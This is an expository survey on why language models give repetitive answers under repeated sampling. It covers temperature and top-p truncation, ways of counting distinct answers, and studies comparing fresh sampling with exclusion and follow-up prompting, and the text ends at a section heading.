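# Output diversity and low-probability content under repeated sampling from language models

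## How a language model chooses an answer, and why rare answers stay out of sight

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, and a sampling procedure then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, so a person who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. The output distribution is the set of all answers the model could give to one prompt under given sampling settings, together with the probability of each. The most probable answer is called the modal answer, and the many answers with low probability make up the tail.

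Users rarely see any of this, because a chatbot normally shows one reply. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for short biographies of made-up historical figures, and most of the figures were named Elara. Someone who read only one biography would have no reason to suspect that the name kept recurring. One of the 13 researchers they interviewed had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT, hundreds of times, so that she could see unusual outputs. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the prompt "Pick a word", and they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

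### From tokens to a whole response

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to one.

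*DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) shows part of one model's list of next-token probabilities. A very small model, SmolLM-135M-Instruct, was given a sentence about text generation that broke off at "computer systems that can". The most probable next token was "generate", at 37.3%, followed by "produce" at 25.0% and "understand" at 7.3%. The token "read" was much further down the list, at 0.325%, though it also continues the sentence well.

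Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The token that the dart hits joins the text, the model computes a new list for the longer text, and the procedure repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

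P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and every token before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each make a response with a probability of only about 0.12, so even a response whose every token is very likely will usually not come out word for word.

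By the same arithmetic, odd tokens are common in aggregate. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token response would then contain at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is almost 1. A single odd token can spoil the rest of the response, because the model conditions every later token on it. Developers therefore rarely sample from the raw probabilities.

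### Temperature and truncation

Two settings do most of the reshaping. Temperature, written T, flattens the token probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. If P(v) is the original probability of token v, the new one is

Q(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes everything, which amounts to always picking the top of the list (greedy decoding). The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) counts temperature among the most commonly used decoding strategies, and adds that people usually find a good value by ad hoc experiment.

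If a prompt has exactly four possible answers, A, B, C and D, each a single token, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 might be 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%. At a temperature of 0.5, A's probability rises to 99.5% and D's falls to about 0.05%. At a temperature of 2, A's falls to 64% and D's rises to 9.5%. The order of the four never changes, and none of their probabilities reaches zero.

Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, does produce zeros. It sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set A* of top tokens whose total reaches a threshold (often 0.9 or 0.95), and discards the rest:

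Q(v) = P(v) / P(A*) if v is in A*, and Q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Dividing by P(A*), the total probability of the kept tokens, makes the new probabilities add up to one. With a threshold of 0.9, A is the only answer kept, so B, C and D can never be drawn. Even in a million samples, every answer would be A. Someone looking at those samples could easily conclude that the model had learned only one answer, when the sampling rule had removed the other three before the draw.

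Truncation removes sensible tokens along with nonsense. In the list from SmolLM-135M-Instruct, a threshold of 0.9 keeps a comma at 0.339% but cuts "read" at 0.325%. Truncation can also remove much more likely words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from the older model GPT-2, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so a threshold of 0.95 removes "was".

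The two settings also interact, because temperature is usually applied before truncation. With a threshold of 0.95, truncation narrowly keeps answer B at a temperature of 1 but removes it at 0.5, where answer A's probability alone exceeds the threshold. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example of the same effect, in which the candidates are the Chinese word for "fox" and the English words "fox", "dog" and "cube". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts enough probability to the English words that truncation removes the Chinese one.

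Some users cannot choose these settings or even find out what they are. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts a temperature, and Parikh warns that the companies hosting models do not apply a requested temperature uniformly. An output distribution measured through a commercial service therefore reflects both the model and whatever the service does to its probabilities.

### One answer, many wordings

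The product formula gives the probability of an exact string of tokens. People who ask how likely an answer is nearly always mean something broader, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" answer a question about the capital of France equally well. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning c as the sum over all the strings s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), for every s that means c.

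In one illustration, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two responses give the same answer, so that answer has a total probability of 0.9, although no single wording has more than 0.5.

Treating the probability of one wording as the probability of the answer can make a common answer look rare. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe in *Surface Form Competition* how different wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed total probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". The low probability of the unusual spelling is weak evidence about whether the model favoured the right country.

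Nobody can compute the sum exactly for free-form text, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Instead, researchers can sample many responses, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the sample to estimate its probability. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses this estimate, which also requires no access to token probabilities. The hallucination detectors in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also work with meanings, because one idea can be worded in many ways.

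Any count of "distinct answers" depends on a judgement about which responses to group together. Kuhn and colleagues group two responses when a separate language model finds that each implies the other in the context of the question. They checked this method by hand on 300 responses and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. That is probably good enough for factual questions, but responses to open-ended requests are harder to group. A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had collected stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and did not know whether to call them similar.

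### The chance of seeing a rare answer

Fresh sampling means giving a model the same prompt n times, each time in a new conversation, so that no answer can influence another. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) distinguishes these independent draws from a procedure in which the model produces a series of answers, each depending on the earlier ones. The calculation that follows holds only for independent draws.

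Let p be the probability of some particular answer. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 9.5%, of appearing at least once in 100 samples. For an answer with probability p, a 95% chance of appearing at least once requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) samples. When p is small, this is roughly 3/p, or about 3,000 samples for the one-in-a-thousand answer.

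| Probability of the answer | Chance of seeing it in 4 samples | Chance in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (A) | 99.99% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 0.05 (B) | 18.5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 0.03 (C) | 11.5% | 95.2% | 99 |
| 0.02 (D) | 7.8% | 86.7% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.004% | 0.1% | about 300,000 |

The average number of distinct answers in a set of samples is the sum of each answer's chance of appearing at least once. For four samples, the sum is 0.9999 + 0.185 + 0.115 + 0.078, or about 1.4. A person who asks four times has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting A every time and about a 1 in 1,500 chance of getting all four answers. With 100 samples, the average rises to 3.8.

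A run of identical replies is weak evidence that the model would never answer differently. If an answer has a probability of one in 1,000, there is a more than 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 samples, and hardly any user asks the same question 100 times. A large service generates far more replies, so its operator should expect some rare ones. If a million people each ask the same question once, about ten will get an answer whose probability is one in 100,000.

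### Base models and assistants

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. The result is called a base model. Barolo notes that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue, so it may not follow the instruction.

Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example instructions paired with good replies. Preference tuning raises the probability of the kinds of reply that people, or models standing in for them, prefer in comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The last two overlap, since a common form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback,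 is itself reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes preference tuning, which scores replies with a learned judge of taste, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores them with a program, such as a unit test or a check for an exact match.

All of these stages change token probabilities, so a base model and the assistant made from it have different output distributions for the same prompt. Many recent assistants also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The probability of an answer is then the sum of the probabilities of every combination of chain of thought and wording that gives that answer.

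### Three meanings of "the model has this in it"

When a surprising answer appears on the 400th attempt, saying that the model "had it in it all along" can mean three different things.

Saying that a model can produce an answer can mean that the answer has some probability under the default prompt, the plain request that an ordinary user would make. This tells us almost nothing by itself, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation every possible string has some probability, including gibberish. The claim is informative only if it says how probable the answer is, and even a sizeable probability may reflect guessing. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday, and picks dates evenly, has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right one. In 1,000 independent samples, the right date would appear at least once with a probability of about 94%.

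It can also mean that the model gives the answer under another prompt. Answer D, which has a 2% probability for the plain question, might become the most common answer once the question rules out A or supplies more context. Whether this reveals anything about the model depends on what the new prompt adds, because a prompt that contains the answer and asks the model to repeat it will work for nearly any answer.

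The strongest reading is that the model represents the answer internally, in the numbers it computes before its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests this for facts. It measures how well a model knows a fact by how often a scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones, and it compares two kinds of score. External scores use only the token probabilities. The internal score comes from a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that uses the model's intermediate computations for a question and a candidate answer. For some questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The researchers had to supply that answer for the classifier to rank, so the test shows that the model's computations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones, not that the model can produce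 it unaided.

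## What the same question returns when it is asked afresh many times

Fresh sampling is the most direct way to estimate how likely an answer is under the default prompt. Researchers have done it on a large scale with requests for single words and with requests for stories and essays, where repeated answers are harder to count. A few answers usually account for most of the probability, though the number depends partly on how researchers decide whether two answers are the same.

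### One word from 105 models

Parikh's census, the source of the "serendipity" figure, has 96 prompts. One is "Pick a word", and the other 95 ask for a member of a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The categories include tools, cheeses, philosophers, virtues and car brands. The 105 models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and nearly all answered every prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1. A program reduces each reply to one lower-case word, merges plurals and known spelling variants, and looks for exact matches. The census yielded 78,348 usable answers.

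| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| A desert | Sahara | 99% |
| A tree | oak | 95% |
| A tool | hammer | 95% |
| A vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| A fruit | apple | 83% |
| Any word | serendipity | 46% |
| A gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| A virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. In the category for any word, the next most common answer after "serendipity" was "apple", with 44 of 816 answers.

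These figures pool all the models, but there was usually little variety within each one. In eight runs, the typical model gave about two different words per category. Eight runs are too few to show a single model's low-probability answers, since an answer with a probability of 5% would be absent from about two-thirds of sets of eight runs.

The 87 models from the major labs were slightly more concentrated than the whole panel, so small or eccentric models do not explain the pattern either. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the major-lab models' free choices, against 28% for the other 18 models. The one-word limit does not explain the pattern, since "oak" still made up 95% of answers when Parikh dropped the limit and took the first answer from each longer reply. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, but Vincent van Gogh was most common in the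 longer ones.

The census also scores each model by how unusual its answers are. The score of an answer a is its surprisal, measured against the pooled answers of all the other models:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (count(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

In this formula, count(a) is the number of times the other models gave the answer a, N is the number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of different words in the whole pool, including those of the model under test. Adding one to the count keeps the score finite for a word that no other model gave. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and 12 different trees came up in all. A model that answers "oak" then scores about 0.1 bits, and a model that names a tree of its own scores about 9.7. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

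Averaged over all categories, the scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. A model can score high in two ways. Claude Fable 5, which scored 1.76, answered "gouda" for cheese and "mango" for fruit in all eight runs, so it was consistent but disagreed with the other models. Phi-4 varied its answers, giving about five different words in eight runs, and much of that variation disappears at low temperature. Thirty-two percent of its answers appeared in no other model's runs. In a sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid members of the category and most of the rest were not, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

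### The second answer is shared too

When a model doesn't give the most common answer, it usually gives the same runner-up as other models. Parikh found that "mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers that weren't "ketchup", and that Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers that weren't Edison. "Broccoli" made up 83% of the vegetable answers that weren't "carrot", and the remaining vegetables together accounted for little more than 1% of all answers to that question. Discarding the modal answer therefore mostly exposes a second common answer and very little of the tail.

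Models differ in how far down the panel's ranking their non-modal answers fall. Of the distinct non-modal answers Claude Opus 4.5 gave, 82% were the panel's second or third choice, compared with 18% for Phi-4. Related models also share particular rare answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 matched a relative most closely on non-modal answers, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendencies.

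Word frequency in ordinary text is a poor predictor of the models' most common answer. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that the models picked. If models chose among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answers would make up 12% of answers on average, but they make up 63%. Within a category, more frequent words do tend to get more answers.

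### How people answer

People have favourite answers too. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers of American undergraduates who, around 2004, had listed as many members of each category as they could. On average, the most common answer accounted for 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. "Oak" was the first tree listed by 31% of students. "Orange" was the first fruit listed by 14% of students and appeared 3 times in 828 model answers.

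The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupations, which was close to a tie, and countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers.

The comparison has several mismatches. The students were starting a list, while the models were giving a single word. The wording differed in six categories, so for those Parikh used answers that an earlier panel of 44 models had given to the matching wording. Wording can change the results considerably, as "diamond" makes up 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" and 88% for "a precious stone". The 20 categories also lean towards ones with an obvious typical member. Finally, each student counts once, while each model counts eight times. When each model got one vote, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'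 in the 14 categories with full data for people. The effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The students were also similar in age and nationality, and a more diverse group would probably have given more varied answers. A twofold gap is probably large enough to be real despite these limitations, but its exact size is uncertain.

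### Counting different answers in longer replies

Exact matching doesn't work for stories, since no two replies will have the same words. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, the stories about Joe and Fido are different answers because their plots differ, while one plot retold with new names counts once.

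They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to apply the rule. On the remaining 100, the model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time (an appendix gives 71%). The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real users. Twenty models, which are now old, answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

When asked the same question ten times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 2.76 different answers and GPT-4o gave 3.88. Smaller models gave more. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 6.66 for the smallest model to 4.03 for the largest, and the smallest of Meta's Llama models averaged 7.74.

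Variety is easy to get if quality doesn't matter, so the benchmark has a second score that combines the two:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × new(i) × u(i)

The sum runs over the k answers in order. A reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scores the quality u(i) of the i-th answer from 1 to 10. new(i) is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. Zhang and colleagues set p, the chance that the user asks for another answer, at 0.8.

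With ten samples, a model that repeated one perfect answer would score 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36, so its later answers added little that was both new and good. The smallest Llama gave varied answers but scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. The smallest Gemma gave answers that were both varied and good, and it had the highest score, 4.63.

Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves as a human baseline. When asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When told to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o answered 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Eight colleagues are a poor sample of people in general, but they are probably more alike than eight strangers, and their answers still varied more than those of most of the models.

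### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its threshold

In the best-known study of longer answers, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, 50 times each. To score how similar the replies were, they ran each one through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts are very alike and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

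Jiang and colleagues found that when one model answered the same request many times, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar replies to each request came from an average of about eight different models.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with replies to unrelated requests, which typically have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible replies to the same request would score higher than that, because they share a topic, language and format. A fairer baseline is the similarity between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river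 and another in which it is a thief.

They used two methods to find pairs of replies with different main ideas among replies that the original team had shared with them. In one, a language model labeled the main idea of each reply, and in the other, they grouped replies by their embeddings. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the groups. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, so two replies can cross the threshold without having the same idea.

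Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request have a similarity above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this excess as a real effect but dispute its interpretation. They also found almost the same average similarity within models, 0.805, in 15 newer models.

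The study's most famous example has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor involving time and described two clusters of replies, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what each reply compared time to. Of 2,150 replies from the original team, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving, which was not the second most common image. Of 750 new replies, 80% used a river. The example therefore has one dominant answer and many rare ones, much like the census. It is also a favourable case, since time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

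Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now describe two visually prominent regions rather than two clusters, and concede that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

Neither team has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Until someone collects real human replies, the evidence supports the claim that models repeat themselves on these requests, but not that they do so more than people would.

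### Claims about the world, compared with web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used web pages as their baseline. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using the same 200 prompt templates for each topic (for example, "write me an essay about" the topic). The replies could therefore differ because of the wording as well as random sampling. A language model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims. Software then grouped claims that imply each other, much as Kuhn and colleagues group answers.

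Their measure is Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for counting species. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, then

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

D is an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. The four answers from the earlier example, with shares of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, give a D of only about 1.5.

The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity of 3,110. GPT-5, the most diverse model, reached 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because Wright and colleagues trimmed the models' samples to make them equally complete, and the search results were often less complete to begin with. Giving the models search results raised their diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, as in NoveltyBench.

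Diversity has risen over time in every family tested except Alibaba's Qwen. If anything, the census suggests the opposite. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models give more conventional words than older ones, although recent Claude models have partly reversed this shift, and there is no clear trend across the panel once small and large models are separated. The two findings are compatible because a model can answer "oak" every time and still put a wider range of claims into its essays.

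Two features of the method affect how to interpret the search result. False claims count towards diversity as much as true ones, so a model's fabrications can raise its measured diversity. The models also ran with a top-p threshold of 0.9, as in the Hivemind study, so truncation may explain some of the missing variety, though neither study measures how much.

### Answers in a format for software

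Programs that call a language model often ask for the reply in JSON, a text format for labelled data. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) repeated an earlier version of the census, with 31 prompts and four runs per model, changing only the format instruction. Asking for JSON raised the share of "serendipity" from 41% to 64% and reduced the number of different words from 52 to 36. Average surprisal over all the prompts fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits.

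Asking for JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and the three that changed had weak favourites to begin with (for insects, "butterfly" overtook "ant"). The variety within each model's answers barely changed, and the main effect was that models agreed more with one another. Some individual answers did shift completely. For example, Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" as a colour in 20 ordinary replies but chose it every time in JSON.

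XML, another format for labelled data, had nearly the same effect as JSON. The data formats YAML and CSV made no significant difference, and asking for the word in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects the cause is training for tool use, in which models learn to write JSON and XML. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the study tried only one wording for each format. Taken individually, only six of the 44 models changed significantly, all towards the common answers.

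This doesn't matter for a program that extracts a date from an invoice, but it does for one that generates survey responses or product recommendations, because its developer may have used chats to judge how varied the model's outputs are.

### Why measures of diversity disagree

A model asked 50 times for a metaphor for time might give 40 about rivers, with no two of the 50 worded alike. Exact matching would count 50 different answers. A judge that looks only at what time is compared to would count perhaps eight, with rivers far more common than the rest. An embedding model might give an average similarity of about 0.8, but 50 mild rewordings of a single metaphor could produce the same average. Each result correctly describes some aspect of the answers, but only the judge's count shows that one metaphor is common and the others are rare.

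Exact matching is the easiest way to check whether two replies are the same, and it works well when the reply is one word. Even then it needs something like a list of equivalent names, so that "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" count as the same dinosaur. Counting shared word sequences extends the idea to longer texts, but it treats a paraphrase as a new answer.

Embeddings reflect an answer's length, layout and tone as well as its content. In an early trial for the census, Parikh used them on free-form answers, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was the clearest outlier among the models. Its replies turned out to be wordier and formatted differently. When its answers were limited to one word, it was in the more conventional half of the models.

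Judges can look past differences in wording and are probably the best of the three for open-ended text, but they make mistakes. The NoveltyBench classifier is wrong on at least a fifth of pairs, and each new reply goes through several comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models favour text resembling their own and that their ratings change with how the instructions are phrased.

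Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings of quality for each of 750 replies and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores agreed less with the human ratings when people rated the replies as about equally good and when people disagreed among themselves, which are the cases where several different answers deserve a high score.

### When repetition is harmless

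For a question with one right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", the ideal output distribution puts all its probability on that answer. Zhang and colleagues also count medical and legal advice as cases where variety is unwanted, because people rely on getting the same correct answer each time.

Recommendations are harder to judge, because a person asked repeatedly for the best car would normally name the same one each time. A model that always picks the RAV4 is consistent in the same way. But many people use the same model, and together they get far less varied advice than they would from their friends. Asking several models adds little variety when the models agree. If 95% of the models' answers are "oak", someone who asks three randomly chosen models to name a tree will get "oak" from all three about 86% of the time.

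*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a model can narrow what people learn, even if its answers are correct, by always giving the same explanation or line of reasoning when other valid ones exist. For example, a student who does not understand the usual proof of a theorem needs a different one, but sampling the same prompt again may only reword the usual one.

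## What happens when the model is asked again for something different

A person can ask a chatbot for a different answer in the same conversation. The prompt then contains the original question, the first answer and the new request. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so each new answer comes from a different output distribution. The answers are also no longer independent draws, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ no longer gives the chance of seeing a rare answer at least once in n answers.

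A follow-up request is the most natural way to ask for something different, but there are others. In exclusion prompting, the user starts a new conversation each time and lists the earlier answers that the model must not repeat. In a list request, the user asks for several answers in one reply, so the model writes the fifth item with the first four already in its context.

### Ruling out the favourite

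Suppose a model obeys the request for a different answer perfectly and nothing else about it changes. In the earlier example with four possible answers, ruling out A leaves the other three with only 10% between them, and dividing each by 0.10 makes them add up to one again. If S is the set of answers already ruled out, the new probability of any other answer v is

Q(v) = P(v) / (1 − P(S)).

| Answer | At first | After ruling out A | After ruling out A and B |
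|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 3% | 30% | 60% |
| D | 2% | 20% | 40% |

Removing the most likely answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest preserves their proportions, so B is still five-thirds as likely as C. Top-p truncation rescales probabilities in the same way, but after removing the least likely answers.

Ruling out A makes D ten times as likely. D is among the first two answers about 20% of the time, compared with 4% for two fresh samples. Four requests always produce all four answers, while four fresh samples do so about once in 1,500 attempts. The gain is large because A was so likely. If the most likely answer had a probability of only 10%, ruling it out would have made each of the others about a ninth more likely.

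Asking for something different can even bring back answers that truncation would normally remove. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p sampling normally keeps only A. Once the request rules out A, B and C together have only 80% of the probability, so top-p sampling also keeps D.

### Why real models need not follow the arithmetic

Asking a language model for "something different" adds text to the prompt but doesn't remove earlier answers from the possible outputs, so the model may repeat itself. It may also give the same answer in different words, such as "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" after "Marie Curie".

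Earlier answers also affect the probabilities of the remaining answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes how models give too much weight to their own past replies, so errors and stylistic habits carry over between turns. A model that has just compared time to a river might next compare it to a stream, even if a thief was initially the more likely comparison. The request for something different could have the opposite effect if the model treats it as a sign that the user wants an unusual answer.

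Rescaling also raises the probability of bad answers by the same factor as good ones. If D is a mistake, its probability still rises from 2% to 20%. Someone who keeps asking after the good answers have run out can get only repeats, refusals and mistakes.

A direct test of the arithmetic would compare the ratio of answer B to answer C before and after ruling out answer A. Most experiments instead count distinct answers, which shows how much a request increases variety but not whether the remaining answers keep the same proportions.

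### Ten models and four ways of asking

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) compared fresh sampling with all three alternatives in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked ten models to pick a well-known chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet or woman philosopher. For each profession, they requested the answer in six formats: a bare name, a quote, or a short article, biography, poem or story. The models ranged from a small version of Qwen 2.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all ran at temperature 1 without truncation.

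For fresh sampling, the researchers put each of the 36 prompts, unchanged, into a new conversation. For exclusion prompting, they added a sentence that began "Make sure it is not about any of the following people" and listed everyone named so far. For follow-up requests, they stayed in one conversation and asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times. For list requests, they added "Generate 10 different responses." to the prompt.

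GPT-4o then picked out the main person in each reply. A name counted as valid if it was on Wikipedia's list for the profession or, failing that, if GPT-4o judged the person well known in it. Two of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and their final labels all matched GPT-4o's.

| Way of asking, ten responses per prompt | Valid names per prompt | Valid names per model, all prompts | Valid names, all models together |
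|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | 2.9 | 54 | 227 |
| Exclusion prompting | 7.8 | 130 | 275 |
| Follow-up requests | 8.2 | 136 | 511 |
| List request | not reported | 107 | 345 |

The first three results columns show average or total numbers of different names, so a person named twice counts once. All three alternatives beat fresh sampling for all ten models. Follow-up requests and exclusion prompting did not differ significantly, and list requests found fewer names per model than either. A model that followed every instruction and made no mistakes would give ten names in ten responses, so an average of about eight is fairly close to the ideal.

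Fresh sampling can miss many of the answers a model can give. In 100 fresh samples, Llama 4 wrote short articles about a well-known physicist, and all 100 were about Stephen Hawking. With exclusion prompting, it named 58 valid physicists in 100 rounds. When 100 independent samples all give the same answer, the combined probability of all other answers is probably below 3%. The other 57 physicists would then average at most about 0.05% each, and a user would need thousands of fresh samples to have a good chance of seeing any particular one.

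The exclusion prompt contained only names that the model had to avoid, so the new names could not have come from it. The result is good evidence that Llama 4 can name these physicists under another prompt. They are still no more likely to appear under the plain request, and the next user who makes it will almost certainly get Hawking.

### A hundred rounds of exclusion

Kirsten and colleagues continued the exclusion prompting for 100 rounds per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 88 valid names, Llama 3.1 averaged 69, Qwen 3 averaged 31 and Qwen 2.5 averaged 26. Each round could add only one name, so the maximum was 100. Gemini 3 Flash reached it when writing biographies of composers, so it had clearly not run out of names. When asked for only a name, it gave 97 physicists, which is still less than a tenth of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list.

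When the models are asked again for a different name, their order is nearly the reverse of their order in fresh sampling. In ten fresh samples, Gemini 3 Flash gave the fewest valid names per prompt, 1.9 on average, and Qwen 2.5 gave the most, 4.0. But Qwen 2.5 had far fewer names to offer when asked for different ones, which shows that a model with little variety in its fresh samples can still have many answers available.

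Across all models, 22% of rounds stalled, meaning they added no new name to the exclusion list. In 17% of rounds the model named someone it had been told to avoid, and in the other 5% GPT-4o found no person in the reply. Stalls became more common in later rounds. Gemini 3 Flash stalled in 5% of rounds and Qwen 3 in 42%.

Qwen 2.5 seldom stalled, but GPT-4o rejected 71% of its names. Its 26 valid names per prompt were the remaining 29%, so it must have produced about 90 new names per prompt. Counting new answers without checking them would have put it among the best models. Some of the rejected names may belong to real people, since GPT-4o was instructed to reject anyone it did not know. But the prompts asked for well-known people, and that instruction does not explain errors such as listing Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

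Exclusion did not always help. In 100 rounds, GPT-4o named 87 valid poets when it wrote biographies but only one when it wrote short stories, although fresh sampling of the story prompt had produced 21. In the stories, it probably avoided the forbidden people by inventing poets, who do not count as valid answers. Invented people and replies with no identifiable person were among the common failures.

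The names also vary from run to run. Under exclusion prompting, GPT-4o gave 79 names. When Kirsten and colleagues changed "a" to "any" in the request, it gave 77, and only 52 names were in both sets. One run of 100 rounds therefore gives a fair idea of how many names a model can produce, but a much poorer idea of which ones.

### Why exclusion led different models to the same names

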